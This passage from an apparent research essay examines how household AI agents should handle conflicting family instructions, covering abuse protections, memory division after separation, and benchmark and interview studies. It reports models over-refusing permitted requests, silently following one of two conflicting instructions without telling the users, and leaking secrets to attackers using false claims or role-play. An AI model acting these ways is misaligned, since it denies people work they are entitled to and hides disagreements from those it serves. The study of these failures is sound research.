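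These protections should apply in every home from the first day, so that Ana doesn't have to ask for them and they don't single her out. They shouldn't depend on the agent noticing abuse. It would miss cases, because a frightened person often says that everything is fine, and it would sometimes accuse a worried husband who only wanted to know whether his wife had landed. Asking Ana about abuse could also be dangerous. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) points out that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, including the partner's phone, so Ben might read the question first.

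Even good protections can cause trouble at the wrong moment. A message saying that Ana has stopped sharing her location would be a courtesy in most marriages, but in this one it would warn Ben. The anoni.net articles on the German survey advise people to plan for their safety before they change or remove anything, because an abuser may notice and become more violent. Deleting a monitoring tool can also destroy evidence. The articles recommend looking for help on a device the abuser has never handled. A company's help page should give this advice before it shows the settings.

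### Who keeps the agent after a separation

Most separations involve no abuse, and the rules for shared lawyers are a fair guide to them. The North Carolina State Bar considered a lawyer who had served a couple for over 15 years, and concluded that the lawyer may not act for one against the other in a domestic case without the other's consent, unless the earlier work has no substantial relationship to it. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Committee Formal Opinion #1988/9-6* (1988) holds that a lawyer who has learned something from one separating spouse that could harm the other should decline to represent both. An agent that has handled a family's money for three years has information relevant to nearly every part of a divorce. It shouldn't help Ana or Ben against the other, so neither should simply keep the agent.

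A household can divide an agent's memory more easily than it can divide a lawyer's. Florida's probate lawyers argued that when one spouse ends an agreement to share information, both keep access to whatever they had already shared. Ana and Ben could each take a copy of the joint accounts, the payments and the instructions they gave together. Each would take their own private history and delete it from the shared system. Karl's records would go with Karl, even if he moves out with Ben. Mia's records would stay hers in both homes, and a new agent could handle her school calendar for both parents without the old memory.

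Material that nobody labeled is hard to sort. During the argument about the roof, Ana might have told the agent that she was afraid of losing her job. If she said it so that Ben would understand her, it belongs in the joint record. If she said it privately, it is hers, and so is any note the agent made about her being anxious over money. Either would be useful to Ben's lawyer. The agent can sort such items years later if it recorded who could see each conversation at the time. Otherwise it will have to guess. When it isn't sure, it should leave the item out of the other spouse's copy until the person who said it, or a court, decides.

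Somebody escaping abuse can't wait for such a division. The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 offers a model because it lets survivors leave a phone plan they share with their abuser. A similar law for household agents would let any adult withdraw their own account, private history and connected services and end everyone else's access to them, even if the administrator objected.

If Ana says she is leaving the household, the agent could stop sharing her information with Ben without asking for much proof. Ben would keep the joint records and his own data and lose only access to her information, so a false claim would gain her little. But removing Ben from the joint bank account should require his agreement or a court order.

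Deciding how to notify Ben of Ana's exit is harder. Florida's rule that a departing lawyer must tell both spouses protects a wife from being deceived, but a similar notice to Ben could put Ana at risk. She should be able to choose when her exit takes effect, with advice from a support service if she wants it. The agent should then tell Ben only that she no longer uses it, without giving her reason or location.

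If she takes Mia with her, reporting Mia's location could lead Ben to a shelter, but hiding it from him could help an abductor. One cautious option is for the agent to stop reporting Mia's location for a short fixed period while a court or child protection service decides. A parent with bad intentions could misuse even this pause, so the company shouldn't be able to extend it by itself.

A phone line is also easier to detach than a person's part in a household's memory, because Ana can't take back what Ben has already read or copied. An exit right protects her much better if the agent kept her private information out of the shared memory from the start.

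## How current models and real households handle such conflicts

A rule for conflicting instructions helps a household only if an agent can follow it and the household's members will accept it. Researchers have tested models mostly in scenarios with fictional office workers. They have also interviewed families, but usually about hypothetical agents or simpler devices such as lamps and air conditioners.

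### Twenty-six models at the office

Muses-Bench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around their formula for weighing ranked users, tests 26 models on three kinds of office work.

In the instruction tests, between two and ten employees tell the model what to do at the same time. A chief executive might want to halt a project while an engineer wants to continue it and blog about it. The model has to list the instructions it accepts, which Yang and colleagues score as

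$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly accepted}}{\text{accepted} + \text{should have accepted}}.$$

If a model should accept four instructions, and accepts three of them plus one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75%. It loses points for obeying the wrong person and for turning down a harmless request. In a separate set of scenarios, the model carries out the instructions, and a program checks what share of the requirements it met, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

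In the access tests, the model guards something like a salary database and has a list of who may see it. Other employees try to get in by falsely claiming permission, applying pressure or role-playing. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people who learned nothing secret, and the utility score is the share of authorized people who got what they asked for. In the scheduling tests, the model must find a meeting time that suits all required attendees. In half of these tests, people don't reveal all their constraints at first, so the model has to ask.

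These are the results for the four best models and the weakest, in percent:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
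| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

Conflicts between the employees' requests made nearly every model less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they weren't. GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%, so conflict doesn't always cause a large drop.

Spelling out the rules didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave four models a register of verified identities and a written procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.8 points worse, and the other two changed so little that it could be chance. A household agreement pasted into an agent's instructions is the same kind of text, so writing down a family's rules may not make the agent follow them.

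Some models also refused too much. GPT-5.2 followed fewer than half of the instructions it could have. In a household, that would be like an assistant stopping Mia's homework reminders because her parents disagree about her phone.

Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% after one round of conversation to 91.1% after ten. This matters if Ben asks about Mia's health questions every evening, because an agent that refuses on Monday but tells him the following week hasn't protected her. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret, but it often withheld information from people who were entitled to it. A household agent that did this might refuse to tell Karl about his own pills. GLM-5.3 did well both at keeping secrets and at sharing information with people entitled to it.

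Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected privacy less well when other people were in the conversation, while GPT-5.2 protected it better. Claude's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over a conversation when colleagues were present, and by 6.6 points when it was alone with the same attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when others were present, but leaked secrets in 32% of the conversations it had alone with an attacker. A company would have to test a household agent both in the family chat and in private conversations.

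Scheduling was the hardest task. The four models that Yang and colleagues checked had success rates 15 to 32 points higher when one organizer spoke for everybody, with the same calendars, so keeping track of several people was a large part of the difficulty. An older model, Llama 3 70B, announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although one participant had just said he was free only at 11:00 or 14:00. An agent that made this mistake under a joint-consent rule would pay the roofer even though Ana had never agreed.

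Family life adds constraints that offices mostly lack. *A Human-Centred AI System for Multi-Actor Planning and Collaboration in Family Learning* (2026) reports that commercial models often failed to write study plans that both suited each family member's role and were feasible for people who get tired and have other things to do.

Muses-Bench shows how well models obey a ranking and guard a secret, but not what an agent should do when two equal members of a household disagree, for example about the roof. It ranks its office workers in advance and instructs the model to follow whoever ranks higher, so a conflict between equals has no correct answer and isn't scored. In the meeting-scheduling task, the participants count equally, but they all want to meet and differ only in when they are free. The employees are also simulated, and scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points when Yang and colleagues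 used a weaker model to play them.

### Models that notice a conflict and don't mention it

A model can properly handle conflicting instructions from two people with equal authority only if it notices the conflict. *ConInstruct*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, tests whether models notice contradictions in a single user's instructions. They wrote 100 requests, such as an email asking a software developer for a product demonstration, and then added demands that couldn't all be met. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and at least ten.

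When He and colleagues asked models directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5%, a measure that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. But when the models simply received the request, they rarely mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the email without comment in 97.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, mentioning the conflict in 45% of cases. It did so more often when there were five or six conflicts, but a family is more likely to have a single conflict among dozens of ordinary instructions.

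*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that 14 newer open-weight models were even less open about such conflicts. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. The count relied on a keyword search, which can miss unusual phrasing, and the tasks were terse ones, such as choosing where to save a file.

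When one person wrote both instructions, this silence is a nuisance, but she can read the email, see that it is too short, and fix it. With two people, it may be that neither can notice the conflict, because Ana knows only about her 21:00 rule and Ben only about his 23:00 one. If the agent quietly follows Ana, she sees her rule working and has no reason to look further, while Ben may think that the agent is faulty or that Mia went to bed early. They never learn that they disagree, so they never discuss it. Joint consent can't work either, because a spouse can't refuse something they haven't heard about.

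According to He and colleagues, the best response is to ask the user for clarification. In a family that isn't enough, because the agent would ask whoever is typing. If Ben is typing and the agent asks him to choose between 21:00 and 23:00, he will choose 23:00. The agent needs to ask both parents.

Telling a model to watch for conflicts helps it catch them but also makes it ask needless questions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o overlooked or ignored a single conflict in 4% of cases instead of 97%, but it also asked for clarification on 40% of requests that contained no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 28%. At Claude's rate, a family making 30 conflict-free requests a day would face about eight needless questions, and would soon start approving anything to make them stop. Newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms. Ordinary software could also catch the simplest conflicts, such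 as two switch-off times for the same phone, and leave only the ambiguous ones to the model.

### Whose line comes first

When a model follows one of two conflicting instructions without mentioning the conflict, its choice can depend on their order. In He and colleagues' tests, models were more likely to follow a demand if it came later in the request. Laddha and colleagues found that the effect of order depended on whether the instructions were in the same message. They tested conflicts between something a user had typed and a note saved from an earlier session, which resembles a conflict between a new instruction and a standing one. Depending on the model, models chose the first line between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in the same message, and between 23% and 63% when each had its own message.

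The two studies found opposite results for a single message. Laddha and colleagues used short, direct commands, whereas He and colleagues added their demands to long writing requests. The studies also used different models, and either difference could explain the opposite results. The only way to tell how a particular household product would behave is to test it.

A programmer could therefore decide the dispute over Mia's phone by accident. If the software lists everyone's standing instructions in one message, the assistant may keep following the parent who joined first. An update that sends them separately may make it follow the other parent instead, without either parent knowing why.

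Telling a model whose instructions take priority doesn't fully resolve conflicts. When Laddha and colleagues labeled instructions with ranks, no model they tested followed even a two-level ranking in 95% of usable replies. This is more evidence that a program outside the model should enforce any ranking the family chooses.

### Robots that prefer safety to privacy

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how ten models that roboticists use, all able to interpret images, choose what to do in the home. The test used 8,707 generated pictures of household scenes, each with several things a robot could reasonably do next. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her.

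Without instructions about which value to prioritize, the models tended to choose actions that favored safety or fit people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When Han and colleagues told them which value to put first, the models chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time if they already tended to favor that value, but only 13% to 25% of the time if the instruction went against their usual preference. Random choice would have scored about 20%. Accuracy stayed below 30% even where the model could correctly identify which value an action served.

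Karl has reason to worry about that result. Telling Ben about a skipped pill looks like the safe choice, so an agent with these preferences would lean toward telling him, and his father's instruction might not stop it. Such an agent would also make a poor trustee, because it would favor any family member who could present their wishes as a matter of safety.

Training seems able to correct much of this. After Han and colleagues trained one small model on their scenes, its accuracy on instructions that went against its preferences rose from 18% to 78%. Most of the ten models tested were small too, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may already do better. The benchmark also tests conflicts between values rather than contradictory orders to the robot, and six in ten of its pictures show only one person.

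### Families who tried an agent or imagined one

Chandra and Navneet designed a shared agent in a workshop with 12 people and tested it with 36, including eight children, six older adults and four neurodivergent adults.

Chandra and Navneet's most useful findings are the complaints they collected about existing assistants. One man said that when his whole family asked at once, "it always answers my wife first." An older person couldn't tell why an assistant had helped a grandson with a game instead of giving a medication reminder. A child complained that it had listened only to Dad about movie night. When the researchers asked for remedies, participants suggested a log showing whom the assistant helps first, an explanation of its choices, and a lock so that a sister couldn't change someone's settings.

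In one trial, researchers had four members of a family type conflicting requests at midnight. The child wanted to play something noisy, one adult wanted to celebrate, another adult wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted the television, lights and music off. According to Chandra and Navneet, the agent gave everyone a satisfying answer. But those answers don't settle whether the music stays on, because the house can't be noisy and quiet at once.

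The 36 testers gave the agent an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. The comparison with systems that use several agents is less reliable, because Chandra and Navneet give two sets of figures for it. In one place their agent scores 90% for fairness against 85% for the alternative, and in another 82% against 61%. They also acknowledge that they designed their automatic scoring to be generous.

Wen and colleagues asked their 13 pairs of parents and teenagers to imagine an agent from each other's point of view. One father and daughter wanted it to record who had done which chores, so they wouldn't argue about whose turn it was. A 15-year-old wanted it to remember how she had handled earlier fights with her brother, so her father wouldn't have to take sides. Parents and teenagers both wanted to make the final decisions about safety themselves.

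That gives some support to an agent that supplies facts and gets people talking, and less to one that decides for them as a trustee would. The support is weak, though, because the participants were mostly comfortable American families describing something they had never used. People who say they want the final decision may feel differently after repeated arguments about a phone. Only one parent from each family took part, so the study couldn't show what two parents want when they disagree.

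### The person who sets it up

Families have lived with shared smart devices for years, so their homes provide more evidence of what people actually do. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) toured the homes of 21 families in Taiwan and interviewed parents and children aged 7 to 12 separately. Fathers more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. Children bargained and resisted but had the least control.

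Hong and colleagues give the example of an air conditioner that someone has programmed to switch off at 2:00. This standing instruction saves energy, but when a child is still awake at that hour, someone other than the person who programmed it has to deal with the problem. Family members' roles also affected what they wanted from future systems, which ranged from central automation to designs that allow for exceptions.

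Researchers had noticed this division well before household agents existed. Hong and colleagues cite older work in which Koshy and others call the people who install and configure devices "pilots" and those who live with the results "passengers". *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) summarizes research by Geeng and Roesner on the "drivers" of smart-home devices and the tensions around them.

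More recent studies still find that control over smart home devices is unequal. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), based on 23 interviews, distinguishes "admins" from "passive users", who control neither the devices nor the data. In its review of earlier research, *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, concludes that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) follows smart homes in Jordan over several years. In its 2022 interviews, employers and heads of households controlled which devices came into the home, while domestic workers, particularly migrant women, had little protection.

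Those workers show that a household agent affects people outside the family. If Karl had a paid carer, the agent's sensors would record her too, but its instructions would all come from the four family members.

This evidence is most relevant to how household members are ranked. If a product leaves the family to work out who controls it, the installer will probably rank highest, even if nobody chose a ranking. But small interview studies can't show how common this is, or that installing a device gives someone power, since the installer may already have had more money or confidence.

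### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines two people with equal authority over one agent, standing instructions from them that conflict weeks later, the participation of a child and an older adult, and feedback from everyone affected. Google's CC can already create the first two conditions in any home where both parents use it.

Researchers could run part of the experiment without families. They could give a model Ana's and Ben's instructions about the phone, add several weeks of unrelated messages, and see what it does at 21:00. They could then repeat the test with the parents' names swapped, and again with the instructions in the opposite order. A model that treats the parents as equals should respond the same way each time, for example by asking both, rather than follow whichever instruction came first.

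The remaining questions need a study in real homes. Suppose 60 families take part, each with two parents, a teenager and a grandparent. Each person first tells the researchers privately what they want on the same list of subjects. The researchers then randomly pick which parent sets up the agent. If that parent gets their way more often than the other, setting up the agent gives people power. If not, the installers in the smart-home studies probably already had that power. With one clear dispute per family, the installer would win between about 37% and 63% of disputes 95% of the time by chance alone. Detecting a small advantage would therefore take more families or more disputes.

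Each family would then live under several rules in random order, each for a few weeks. These would include a ranking, joint consent with a named person to break ties, and authority divided by subject. The agent should make real decisions only about things that are easy to reverse, such as the heating and the television. The researchers should present the roof, the pills and the health questions as written scenarios, so that they don't reveal a teenager's real secret to her father.

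Everyone, including those who had no right to give instructions, would rate the results in private, and the parents wouldn't see Mia's ratings. The researchers should publish each person's scores separately, because an average can hide one person's discomfort. If Ana, Ben and Mia each give the agent 5 out of 5 and Karl gives it 2 because his room is cold, the average is still 4.25, slightly higher than the score for Chandra and Navneet's agent. Karl may be too polite to give a low rating, so the researchers should also record the temperature in his room, how often each person got their way, and whether the agent told the people entitled to know that there was a conflict.

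They should also ask people to rate how the agent reached its decision, separately from whether they liked the result. Some of Chandra and Navneet's participants wanted explanations as well as different outcomes. If people who lose a dispute mind much less when the agent has consulted them and given a reason, that would support giving the agent a duty to consult like the one trustees owe their beneficiaries. If they mind just as much, families may care more about who has the power to decide.
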